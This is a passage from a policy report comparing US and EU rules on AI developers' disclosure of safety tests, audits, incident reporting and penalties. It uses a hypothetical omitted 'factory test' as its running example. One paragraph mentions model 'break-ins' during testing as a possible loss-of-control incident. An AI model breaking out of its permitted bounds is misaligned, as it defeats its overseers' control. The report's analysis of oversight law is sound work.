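Illinois requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help projects that use software to collect evaluation results. Its timetable has an odd gap, because the summaries cover assessments made under a safety framework that developers don't have to have until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

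### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would give the government more of the underlying material than any of these state laws. The main differences show up when it is set beside the two state laws with the most detailed texts:

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published on release | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same, in machine-readable form | Each risk assessment and its results |
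| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Unredacted text | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it for five years; auditor can read it | Developer keeps it for five years; auditor can read it; government receives a copy |
| Auditor | None | Annual, from 2028 | Annual, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

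This report's description of the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that they can apply to a developer that fails to obtain its audit as well as to one that misleads the public.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer that redacted its report to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill also defines an incident more broadly, counting any loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt. Anthropic might therefore have had to report the break-ins within three days, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and a company could argue that a model following its test instructions was never out of control.

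The licensed verifiers would have the strongest position of any outsider under these laws. They would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years. They could see unredacted records and speak to staff. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report before officials read it. The verifier's lead official would have to certify that the report omits no material information, and the report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. A developer would find it much harder to hide an omitted factory test from such a verifier than from an Illinois auditor.

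The duty to publish "each assessment" may not settle the factory case, because the bill defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed verifier. Read literally, the public reporting requirement would not cover the developer's own tests. The sponsors can hardly have meant this, since the same passage refers to assessments made under the developer's framework, but a company's lawyers would notice it. The bill's ban on false impressions is also limited to what a developer conveys "knowingly", a word that the Californian and Illinois bans don't contain.

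The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received it on 23 July 2026 and sent it to two committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless it passes first, the bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but think divided government makes the outcome uncertain.

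AI companies have not opposed the idea in general. OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would also require companies to test models, be transparent about the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). In September, senators also proposed a measure to have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

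A federal law could also weaken state protections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. If Congress kept the limits on state law but weakened the provisions on verifiers in negotiations, the public could end up with less than Illinois has already promised.

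### Whether trade secrets can defeat a disclosure law

No court has yet settled how far a company can resist such laws on trade-secret grounds. The closest case is still xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. According to IAPP, xAI argued that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation and violate constitutional protections for speech.

In March 2026, the judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and that the court found its claim too abstract. This requirement is awkward for a company that wants to keep the information secret, though courts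 can examine evidence in private.

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling on xAI's appeal later that year.

Even if xAI wins, its victory might do little to help the developer of the factory test. SB 53 and SB 315 let developers redact trade secrets, so a company would find it harder to claim that these laws destroy its property. The free-speech argument threatens the laws more, because a company that can redact its trade secrets can still object that the state is forcing it to speak.

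### Promises and investigations

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses similar subjects but is not legally binding, though President Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue a signatory for leaving the factory test out of its card, and the accord gives the public no right to read the auditor's findings. However, a company that publicly promises an audit and never arranges one could face a claim that it deceived its customers.

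Investigators have the power to obtain records, but they usually begin only after something has gone wrong or attracted suspicion. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can issue document demands that courts will enforce, and Senate committees can issue subpoenas. An individual member of Congress can only request information, so Anthropic was able to answer Greg Casar's questions incompletely. Australian parliamentary committees can also order witnesses to produce documents, but they would struggle to enforce such an order against a company whose staff and files are in California.

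A subpoena for all tests of a model would cover the factory test, its transcripts and the emails about whether to publish it. None of the routine reports required by the American laws contains that much. But investigators might keep all of it confidential, and they can only obtain records that still exist. A company cannot legally destroy records once it knows that investigators want them, but it could have deleted the transcripts a year earlier without violating SB 53.

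### Who would learn of the factory test

The answers depend on the developer having made no claim in its card that the test contradicts. If the developer did make such a claim, each of the three state laws, once in force, would forbid it as misleading, and the state could sue.

| Rule | The public | An authority | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Perhaps in outline | Yes: in the model report if the developer signed the code, otherwise on request | Perhaps, if the Commission appoints experts to evaluate the model |
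| California SB 53 | Only if the test formed part of a formal risk assessment and the summary is incomplete without it | Not routinely | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably as in California | Not routinely | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California; from 2028 perhaps through the redacted audit report | From 2028, the same redacted report | Yes, from 2028, if the auditor asks for it |
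| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, if the test counts as an "assessment" | Yes, through the verifier if the developer is large enough | Yes |
| White House accord | No right | No right | Only on terms the company accepts |
| Investigation by the FTC or a Senate committee | Only if the investigators publish it | Yes, if they demand it | Not applicable |

In December 2026, the AI Office is the only body in the table with a routine right to learn of the test. American customers have no clear right to learn of it, and neither do American regulators unless they already suspect something. The same model may well be on sale in both the EU and the United States, but the AI Office must protect confidential information, so what it learns won't necessarily help anyone in the United States.

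The maximum penalties also differ widely. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of a year's revenue, while Europe's is $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for leaving an unlawfully incomplete report uncorrected for 100 days could be up to $100 million. A court might count several violations where this example counts one. But a developer that expected to lose a large contract over the factory test could rationally prefer the Californian fine, especially as the Attorney General would first have to find out that the test existed.
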